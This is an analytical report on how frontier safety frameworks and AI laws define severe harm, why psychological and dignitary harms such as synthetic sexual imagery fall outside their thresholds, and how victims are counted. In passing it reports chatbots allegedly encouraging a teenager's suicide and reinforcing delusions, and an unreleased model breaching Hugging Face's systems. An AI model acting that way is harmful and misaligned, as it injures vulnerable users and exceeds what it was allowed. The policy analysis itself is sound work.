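# Weighing psychological and dignitary harms against physical harms in AI risk frameworks

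## Physical, psychological and dignitary harm in AI risk assessment

AI risk assessment means working out what harm an AI system could do, how bad and how likely that harm is, and whether to build, release or restrict the system as a result. Companies that train the most capable models publish their own rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Regulators and standards bodies also have rules. Anyone who writes such rules has to decide which harms to count and how much weight to give each. Much of the available guidance comes from engineers who were thinking about power stations and aircraft.

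Physical harm is death, bodily injury or bodily illness. Psychological harm is lasting distress or mental disorder, such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Dignitary harm is treating someone as less than a person with standing and control over their own body, image or name. Theories of dignity differ a good deal, but for this section, the most important part of the definition is that a person can suffer dignitary harm without feeling anything.

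The Council of the EU's text of the AI Act lists physical, psychological, societal and economic harm in its fifth recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. The list does not include dignitary harm, but the recital also covers harm to fundamental rights, and EU law counts dignity among those rights.

Physical, psychological and dignitary harms overlap. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with the chatbot ChatGPT. According to his family's lawsuit, he began using it for schoolwork, and over thousands of exchanges it became a "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025). The harm the family alleges was mostly psychological until it ended in his death. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, denies responsibility. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company argued in its reply to the court that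 Raine had misused the product, had a history of mental illness and had ignored several suggestions to seek help.

An assessor who classifies such a case by its outcome will record only one death. That may be adequate for the person who died, since the death is the larger loss, but it omits everyone who had similar conversations, became ill and survived. The litigation against OpenAI includes both groups. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October 2026 concerning the death of a fifteen-year-old and the mental health of people who are alive. At the start of December, families were still testing whether the law can hold the company responsible in a San Francisco courtroom, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

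Public authorities tend to focus on physical harm. Eight US states sued OpenAI in the same month, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, observe that the examples of harm in the complaints are mostly physical or can lead to physical harm: encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, and the reinforcement of delusions. Psychological harm appears in the complaints largely as a possible cause of physical harm.

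### Three cases

Synthetic sexual abuse means making or sharing AI-generated sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The three kinds of harm are easier to tell apart here than in a suicide. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to turn an ordinary photograph of an adult into a sexual image. The following cases all involve this act and differ only in its effect on the person in the photograph.

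- Case A: the person never learns that the image exists.
- Case B: the person finds out and has marked anxiety for some months, then recovers.
- Case C: the person finds out and develops lasting depression or post-traumatic stress.

All three people suffer dignitary harm. The people in cases B and C also suffer psychological harm, which in case C may create a risk of self-harm and so of physical harm. An assessor who looks only for bodily injury will probably find no harm in any of the three cases. An assessor who looks for illness will find it in case C and very likely in case B, but not in case A.

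### From harm to decision

The usual method for deciding how to respond to potential harms comes from product and industrial safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards organisations for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The assessor identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then each hazard. The assessor then estimates the risk from each hazard and judges whether it is tolerable. If it is not, the designer reduces the risk and the procedure starts again.

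The simplest way to combine the two elements is to multiply them:

risk = likelihood × severity

An accident with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of one death a year, the same as an appliance that reliably kills one person every year. Many people would still treat the two differently and want special precautions against the accident. That preference is one reason to give catastrophes their own framework. It also explains why harms that are already happening, with modest severity and a likelihood close to one, can look out of place in such a framework.

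Multiplying requires a number for severity, but assessors often have only a ranking. A severity scale is a table that sorts harms into levels such as minor, severe and catastrophic. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, describes a four-level scale for consumer products that runs from effects first aid can treat to long-term damage to health or death. The levels depend partly on whether the injured person can recover. This test is also helpful for mental injury, since recovery accounts for most of the difference between case B and case C.

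MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate each reported AI incident in thirteen categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories derive from a taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The other three are psychological harm, harm to knowledge and belief, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker's makers warn that the scale misses diffuse harm because it rates single incidents. Diffuse harm falls on many people in separate events, none of which is a disaster by itself.

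A severity scale grades harm that has happened or that someone has imagined in detail. Developers of new models have to act earlier, so they use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer picks an outcome it regards as severe, works out what abilities would let a model make that outcome much more likely, and tests for them before release. The strictest frameworks define the severe outcome by deaths, grave injuries and large financial losses. A harm that nobody picks at the start gets no threshold and no test under the framework, however common it later turns out to be.

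### Whether safety should cover more than physical harm

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case by people from safety engineering for widening the list of harms. It starts from system safety, which developed in the nuclear and aviation industries between the 1950s and the 1980s. System safety aims to reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level, and its practitioners have taken harm to mean physical damage to people, property and, more recently, the environment. Fearnley and colleagues think there were decent reasons for this: nearly everyone agrees that physical harm is bad, it is comparatively easy to observe and measure, and older machines could do little other harm. When engineers did consider people's mental states, it was mostly because these could lead to physical harm, since an overloaded pilot may crash.

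They argue that AI systems have changed the range of possible harms, and that psychological harm now deserves attention in its own right. They support this with examples. Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about households led by grandparents by telling the user to die. In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 per cent of prompts on the subject, and 32 per cent of the pictures from image generators showed unhealthy bodies. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that a Character.ai chatbot deepened his isolation and depression, which the company denies. In medicine, an automated telephone assistant that takes over routine consultations may leave clinicians with only the hard ones and wear them out faster.

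They cite social media regulation as a precedent, where legislators came to count psychological harm. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological". They also argue that assessors now have the data and clinical instruments to assess psychological harm. They illustrate this with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool that puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with controls in between. In their example, the event is toxic output from a chatbot. Poor monitoring is a cause, and adversarial testing is a control that might prevent the event. The consequences are major and minor psychological harms, which limits on how much a person can use the system might reduce.

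The precedent shows that lawmakers accept this category of harm, but it isn't evidence that anyone can measure it well. The examples establish only that the harm is possible, so they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harm, by which they mean broad damage to communities and institutions, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. One reason is that such harm is indirect and slow, it depends on politics and economics as much as on the system, and testers cannot identify it from a model's outputs. The other is that including it would leave the discipline without clear boundaries. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that the word "safety" had come to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", and the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks what would become of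 the US workplace safety agency if it also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. They propose that safe AI should cover physical and psychological harm, while ethical AI should cover those and also social, moral, cultural, political and economic harm.

The practical argument for this line also counts against including psychological harm. CSET notes that injury is easy to observe and mental harm may not be. Depression has many causes and develops slowly, and OpenAI's reply in the Raine case shows how a defendant can use that. Researchers have partial answers. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tracks eight chatbot behaviours with a plausible path to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or to have emotions, each of which an annotator can spot in a single response. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes tests of four language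 models in simulated conversations that draw on real cases and follow a user's decline from early warning signs to acute crisis. Both methods measure what a model does, but not how many people it makes ill. If such proxies are good enough for psychological harm, it is hard to see why they would not be good enough for some systemic harms. For example, an auditor can compare a hiring model's scores for matched applicants of different races without a theory of how injustice reproduces itself. I would say systemic harms are harder to assess on the whole, but not in every case.

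The line also seems to be in a slightly different place from where *Risk of What?* puts it. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by two of its authors (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), describes the older tradition as covering severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as well as bodily damage. The standards are ambiguous on this point. Electropedia's entry *harm* (2013) preserves a 1999 definition, "physical injury or damage to the health of people", together with damage to property or the environment. The 2014 ISO/IEC guide drops the word "physical". On a plain reading, depression is damage to health, so conventional safety arguably already covered case C.

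Fearnley and Habli borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. Creep is vertical when a concept expands to include milder instances and horizontal when it expands to include new kinds of thing. Admitting case B would be vertical creep, and admitting case A horizontal. They see benefits in both, since wider definitions push developers to state which harms they have considered and for whom they have reduced them. They also see drawbacks, including disputes over the field's purpose and a word so broad that it no longer guides anyone. They decline to say whether the widening is progress on balance.

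*Risk of What?* defines psychological harm broadly enough to include passing frustration and sadness as well as mental illness, on the ground that a diagnostic threshold would miss much of what users go through. Fearnley and colleagues argue that a low threshold for harm does not mean a low threshold for calling a system unsafe, because the risk must still be unacceptable. That is correct, but whoever judges acceptability must still decide how much frustration equals how much depression.

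Case A is the more serious problem for their proposal. It involves no bodily injury or distress, so it falls outside safety as they define it. Yet neither of their reasons for excluding systemic harm applies to it. The victim is one identifiable person, the wrong is complete as soon as the image exists, and a tester can find out in an afternoon whether a model will produce such an image. Even ten thousand such images, though a diffuse harm, are separate cases that an assessor can in principle count. The paper omits dignitary harm to individuals because it goes straight from physical and psychological harm to systemic harm.

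### Where underweighting can enter

Critics who say AI risk frameworks underweight psychological and dignitary harm may mean any of three faults, each with a different remedy.

The weight given to a single case may be too low. A method that measures only lost health will give case A a weight of zero, and it may give case C too little weight if the underlying surveys understate how bad it is to live with depression. The remedy is to raise the weight or to add a separate entry for harms that a health measure cannot record.

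Rating incidents one at a time, as the MIT tracker does, can miss the scale of a widespread harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an assessor treats one instance of case C as equal to a fiftieth of a death. Ten thousand instances then equal 200 deaths, but an assessor who rates each one separately will record ten thousand moderate events and no catastrophe, even if the weight is exactly right. Whether it is legitimate to add small harms to different people and compare the total with deaths is a moral question as well as an arithmetical one, and an assessor who never adds them has implicitly taken a position on it.

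A framework's rule on which harms can trigger action may exclude psychological and dignitary harms. A company can weigh case C correctly, count every instance, arrive at the equivalent of 200 deaths and still release the model, because its framework allows only certain outcomes to delay a release. Giving the harm ten times the weight would not change that decision. A narrow trigger can be deliberate, and a company may reasonably answer that it deals with sexual images through usage rules and filters instead. An auditor should then ask whether anyone responsible for those rules and filters has the authority to hold back a model when the safeguards fail.

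## What frontier safety frameworks and laws count as severe harm

Which harms can trigger action usually depends on a short definition of severe or catastrophic harm, sometimes only a footnote. Two developers can both promise to prevent catastrophe when one means events many times larger than the other does. It helps to check which kinds of harm count, how many people must be harmed or dollars lost, whether the losses must come from one event, and what the developer must do once a model could cause them.

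### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or keep developing. Under the first footnote of Version 2 (April 2025), a harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer "grave injury", or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms.

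OpenAI does not define "grave injury". On an ordinary reading, the term covers post-traumatic stress that disables someone for years, but none of the threats OpenAI describes in the framework depends on mental injury. "Economic damage" could in principle include the cost of treatment and lost work, so widespread enough mental illness might meet the threshold on economic grounds alone, but dignitary harm has no obvious way to qualify under either term.

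OpenAI gives its closest attention to "tracked categories", which are capabilities that create a risk meeting five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area leads to harm on the scale of the footnote.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
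- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

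Under these commitments, a harm covered by the framework can delay a company's most important product and raise its computing costs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It cited early evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and an incident in which another unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first for any of the company's models.

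Synthetic sexual abuse meets, at least arguably, four of OpenAI's five criteria, but it fails on severity. The path from an image generator to the abuse is obvious, and the abuse is easy to test for, which satisfies the second criterion. Whether the harm is net new is arguable. People could fake such pictures in 2021, but a schoolchild could not make a hundred convincing ones in an afternoon for free, and OpenAI's wording covers scale, cost and perpetrator. The harm is arguably irremediable because nobody can reliably remove an image from the internet. To find it severe, an assessor would have to treat lasting mental illness as grave injury and then add up the victims until they numbered thousands. The footnote doesn't rule out either step, but nothing suggests that OpenAI intends them.

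Mental illness that develops over months of conversation with a chatbot also fits poorly with the fifth criterion, which covers harm that is instantaneous or irremediable. The illness develops slowly, and the harm can mostly be remedied because the developer can change the model in the meantime.

### The removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had four tracked categories, including persuasion. Persuasion was the closest of the four to psychological harm, although it dealt mainly with changing people's beliefs and actions rather than making them ill. OpenAI dropped it in version 2. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

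OpenAI explained that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion. It did not say which criterion persuasion fails. OpenAI also took nuclear and radiological capabilities off the tracked list, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It moved them to a second list of "research categories", for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Persuasion went on neither list, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI did not think persuasion could cause harm on the required scale, and not merely that it was hard to measure.

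OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement even though a model does not directly injure anyone by speeding up research. It does so because faster progress might outrun the company's ability to notice and control new dangers, with consequences it calls hard to predict. So a harm can qualify even when the route to it is indirect and uncertain, if the possible outcome is large enough.

OpenAI still addresses persuasion in its safety work. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns it to the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these sets a level of model ability at which OpenAI must stop a release.

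Version 2 is still the version to consult, but it may soon be replaced. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's safety announcements between early October and early November include no new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with two new models on 17 November, has sections for the same three tracked categories, and the passages quoted from it in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) still use the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI has talked about using the rewrite to bring together safeguards across training and deployment and to reflect what future models can do, but it has not mentioned widening the list of harms.

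### OpenAI's second definition

Another OpenAI framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, uses a different definition. It sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, chiefly under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers "systemic risks", which include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

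These thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the threshold for deaths is lower by a factor of at least 40 and the threshold for financial damage by a factor of at least 200. But the Preparedness Framework does not require the deaths to come from one incident, so 2,000 deaths in separate events could satisfy its severity criterion, at least on paper, but not the numerical test in the newer framework.

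Dividing the financial threshold in each definition by its death threshold also gives a rough idea of how the drafters weighed lives against money. One definition sets the thresholds at $1 billion and 50 deaths, which is $20 million per death. The other, if read as $200 billion and 2,000 deaths, gives $100 million per death, but that figure depends on how one interprets two vague phrases. The drafters may not have intended either figure as the price of a life. Neither document has a comparable threshold for mental illness or loss of dignity, so an assessor can't work out how many cases of depression would match the 50 deaths.

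OpenAI lists four categories of systemic risk: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It had removed much of what harmful manipulation covers from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, and presumably brought it back because the EU code requires it. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. A chatbot that deepens a lonely user's delusions doesn't clearly fit that description, since nobody is pursuing a strategy.

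OpenAI describes three tiers of model capability for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. It also lists harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand. The company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and it judges acceptability by reviewing the tiers for each category. Because manipulation has no tiers, OpenAI hasn't stated what level of manipulative ability would make a model unacceptable.

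### Other developers and the laws

Definitions of severe harm tend to be similar because their drafters borrow from one another. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria.

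Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The 2023 version explained "catastrophic" as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is close to OpenAI's later footnote.

Google DeepMind gives no figures. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which is about "severe risks", added harmful manipulation to the domains it covers (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The new domain concerns models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm "at severe scale". This goes further than OpenAI's treatment because it makes manipulation a capability threshold. The harm must still be severe in scale, and DeepMind does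 not say how an assessor should count distress towards that.

Meta's framework of February 2025 covers catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta gives no figures but requires an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

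California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The statute counts serious injury, whereas OpenAI's summary of its own legal test mentions only fatalities. An incident that left 60 people with permanent brain damage and killed nobody would meet the statute's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's. The statute doesn't define "serious injury", so a court could conceivably include mental injury.

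The statute also requires that the model be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list does not include encouraging a user's suicide or making a sexual image at a user's request.

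New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and was similarly limited to weapons and autonomous crimes, but it did not include the words "single incident". The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June bill is not a reliable guide to the amended text.

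The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It requires them to assess the same four risks that appear in OpenAI's governance framework. It also calls on them to consider others, and its examples include risks to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

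The code is therefore the only one of these texts that names synthetic sexual abuse as a risk a frontier developer might have to treat as systemic. But the duty is weaker than for the four compulsory risks, because the developer first decides whether the risk is systemic for its own model. OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as the public summary of its compliance with the code, currently covers only the four compulsory risks.

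| Document | Deaths or injuries | Money | Mental health or rights | Must harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Neither | No, but it must be instantaneous or irremediable |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Neither; manipulation has no tiers | Yes, for the numerical test |
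| Anthropic, first scaling policy (2023) | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Neither | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, third framework (2025) | No figure | No figure | Neither; manipulation has a threshold | Not stated |
| Meta (February 2025) | No figure | No figure | Neither | No, but it must be instantaneous or irremediable |
| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | Neither | Not stated, but the figures concern attacks |
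| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Neither | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion or more | Neither | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No figure | No figure | Both | No |

### How the single-incident rule works

Suppose that each case of some harm is as bad as *w* deaths, and that incident number *j* harms *n*ⱼ people. An assessor who adds up all the harm from a model compares the total with a threshold *T*:

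*w* × (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + …) > *T*

Under a single-incident rule, the assessor looks at each incident separately and asks whether any one of them is large enough:

*w* × *n*ⱼ > *T* for at least one *j*

If every incident has one victim, the second test reduces to *w* > *T*. With a threshold of 50 deaths, a single case would have to be worse than 50 deaths to count. In the earlier illustration, where ten thousand cases add up to 200 deaths, the largest incident is equivalent to 0.02 deaths. If the assessor decides that each case is as bad as a death, the total rises to 10,000 and the largest incident to 1, which is still far below 50. No plausible disability weight, survey of public attitudes or compensation award would bring a single case above the threshold.

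The rule excludes harm spread across separate incidents, whether or not that harm is psychological. It counts fifty-one deaths from one poisoning, but not fifty-one suicides after separate conversations with a chatbot. It also excludes the $2 billion lost if a million people each lose $2,000 to separate AI-assisted scams. Psychological and dignitary harms are excluded more often because they usually reach people one at a time, whereas some physical harms, such as those from explosions and epidemics, affect many people at once.

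Much depends on what counts as one incident. A developer might release a faulty update that makes a chatbot encourage delusions in thousands of users on the same day. That could be one incident because it has a single cause, or thousands because each victim is counted separately. The same question arises when users make thousands of sexual images with one feature within days, as they did with Grok around the start of 2026. California's law does not define "incident" on its own. Even if it were read to treat all these harms as one incident, that would make little difference, because the model must also be doing one of the things the statute lists.

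The practical case for the rule is that investigators can date a single event and trace its causes, and developers can build a test around a specific attack. When harm accumulates over a year, someone has to separate the model's contribution from everything else happening in the victims' lives. Still, the EU definition omits the rule, and a harm's ability to spread is part of what makes it systemic under that definition.

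### Why companies keep the scope narrow

OpenAI's two frameworks contain most of the industry's case for a short list of severe harms. OpenAI believes that a high bar directs attention to the gravest dangers. A capability threshold also needs a test, so testers must be able to tell from a model's performance whether it is close to enabling the harm. The company wants to concentrate on what frontier models make newly possible, and it thinks other tools suit some harms better. For example, it supports rules on labelling the origin of AI-generated content as a response to persuasion, and it prefers monitoring after release for influence operations.

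Someone can prefer to address a harm with other tools and still think it is grave, new and easy to test for. This does not settle how well these reasons justify the current thresholds.

### Where other harms go

Companies address much of the rest through usage policies, which are rules for customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since 12 November, gathers the company's rules on fake accounts and covert influence into one section and clarifies its requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance. Anthropic based the update partly on misuse it saw in the previous year. A usage policy can therefore respond to harms that are already happening, which a capability threshold is poorly suited to do. But it regulates what customers do with a model and does not by itself determine whether the company should release the next one.

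Developers also run baseline safety tests on harms that their frontier frameworks omit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on responses to users under 18, and another on mental health that uses simulated conversations with adversarial users. Neither is in the same chapter as the preparedness assessment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, also lists a test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI therefore does consider psychological harm when it assesses a model, and a poor result on these tests may well lead it to retrain the model or add a safeguard. The Preparedness Framework does not require either step, but it does require adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity.

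Anthropic has come closest to putting all the harms in one scheme. In April 2025 it published five dimensions it uses to consider the effects of its models: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy. Individual autonomy, which covers people's freedom to make decisions about their own lives, is the closest of the five to dignitary harm. Anthropic uses the list to guide its usage policy, testing and enforcement, and presents it as a complement to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The list has no weights, so a reviewer can't use it to determine how much psychological harm would outweigh a given physical harm, and no score on it obliges Anthropic to delay a model.

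## Counting the people harmed by synthetic sexual abuse and by chatbots

Comparing harms requires knowing how many people each one affects, how severely and for how long. Multiplying the three gives a rough total, so an estimate of victims that is ten times too high makes the total ten times too high. For synthetic sexual abuse, researchers have fair estimates of the number of people affected, indirect evidence on severity and very little evidence on duration. For chatbots, they have estimates of how many users show signs of distress, but know much less about how much of that distress the chatbots cause.

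### Surveys of victims

The most direct way to count victims is to ask a representative sample of people whether it has happened to them. *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a report by UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, has the largest set of answers from children. It draws on Disrupting Harm, a project that UNICEF runs with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. In 2024 and 2025, the researchers surveyed around 9,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in nine countries in Latin America, eastern Europe and South Asia. They asked how often in the past year "someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Children could answer never, rarely, sometimes, often or very often, and the researchers counted every answer except "never" as a yes.

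The share who said yes ran from 0.4 per cent in Montenegro to 4.3 per cent in North Macedonia, with an average of 2 per cent across the nine countries. Scaled up to the population, that is about 1.1 million children in one year, roughly half a million of them in Brazil. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 children in each country, so Brazil's 3 per cent comes from about thirty children. Even if the sample were as good as a simple random one, chance alone could put the true Brazilian figure anywhere between about 330,000 and 680,000. The estimate is enough to show that the abuse reaches hundreds of thousands of children there, but not to detect a modest change from one year to the next. UNICEF Innocenti also warns against ranking the countries, because children's willingness to disclose abuse differs between them.

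In February, UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reported a slightly larger total from the same project, at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries. The two totals cover different sets of countries, so the later, smaller one does not show a decline, and they should not be added together. UNICEF also said that the rate was one child in 25 in some countries. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026), a news report on the statement, gave one in 25 as the rate for the whole study. An assessor who copied that rate would be using about twice the average in the nine-country data.

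For *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 through an online panel in March and April 2026. Of these respondents, 6.4 per cent said that someone had used the internet or a mobile phone to share sexual images of them without their consent. Of that group, 26 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 17 to 35 per cent) said that AI was involved in at least one incident. This implies that about 1.7 per cent of the whole sample, or some thirty people, had experienced such an incident involving AI.

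That is close to UNICEF Innocenti's 2 per cent, but partly by coincidence. The Australian figure covers all of childhood rather than one year, and it counts only images that someone shared, whereas the UNICEF question also covers images that someone made and kept. The follow-up question was about any use of AI, which might mean an altered voice or a message written by a chatbot. Cubitt and colleagues also treated "I don't know" as a no, which probably makes their figure too low. Fewer than one in twenty of the people they invited were included in the sample, and their weighting corrects for age, sex and location but not for other ways in which participants might be unrepresentative.

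Girls in this survey were more likely than boys to have been victims of online sexual abuse, defined as non-consensual image sharing or sexual requests from an adult. Among victims, however, 27 per cent of boys said AI was involved, compared with 9 per cent of girls. The difference is statistically significant, although it depends on a few dozen people. If it also appears in other surveys, an assessor who counts only girls will miss a large share of the victims of abuse involving AI.

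Adults are also victims of synthetic sexual imagery. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries and reported in 2024 that 2.2 per cent had been victims.

None of these surveys can count case A from the first section, in which the person never learns that the image exists. UNICEF Innocenti acknowledges that its figures may be too low for this reason. The omission matters a great deal for dignitary harm but less for psychological harm, because people are not distressed by an image they don't know about, though they may be if they find out later.

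Some surveys ask about other people instead. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a survey by Thorn, a US child protection organisation, in which one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. This figure can't be converted into a number of victims, because many respondents may know of the same victim. In a school of 1,000 pupils, 500 might answer yes because of one widely known incident with a single victim.

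### Images, reports and victims

Child protection organisations mostly count images or reports. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it taken down. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house for reports from technology companies and the public.

Suppose a pupil makes 40 synthetic images of two classmates and posts them in a group chat, and three people report it. The count is 40, three or two, depending on whether it covers images, reports or victims. If nobody reports it, there are still two victims. If someone generates 10,000 images of children who do not exist, there may be 10,000 illegal images and no identifiable victim.

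The published figures are hard to interpret without knowing what they count. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2023 IWF investigation that found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images on one dark web forum in a single month. This indicates how much material offenders were producing, but not how many children it depicted. Estimates of Grok's output around the start of 2026 are also counts of images. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, reports to the IWF that contained actionable AI-generated material rose by 380 per cent in 2024. Global Issues gives a larger increase for the United States, from 4,700 "cases" in 2023 to over 67,000 in 2024, without defining a case. These look like reports to a clearing house, and an assessor should not treat them as 67,000 children.

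Reports can also rise when companies search harder or get better at recognising AI-generated images, even if the amount of abuse has not changed. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that companies do not always tell NCMEC whether AI made or altered an image, since some label such material only when they are confident and others may not label it at all. A change in one large company's labelling could therefore look like a surge in abuse.

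Most victims never report anything. UNICEF Innocenti's surveys in 21 countries, which asked about all sexual abuse through digital technology, found that children told nobody about 41 per cent of incidents. Fewer than 1 per cent reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. Reports are useful for planning how many investigators and moderators to hire, and they can give early warning of a new kind of material, but surveys are better for estimating how many people are harmed.

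Even an accurate count of victims misses repeated harm to the same person. Offenders use AI to make new images of people who were abused years ago and whose original images still circulate. Each new image may harm the person again without changing the count. Assessors can capture this by also recording the number of episodes for each victim. In the Australian survey, the median victim of non-consensual image sharing had experienced it twice.

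### Severity and duration

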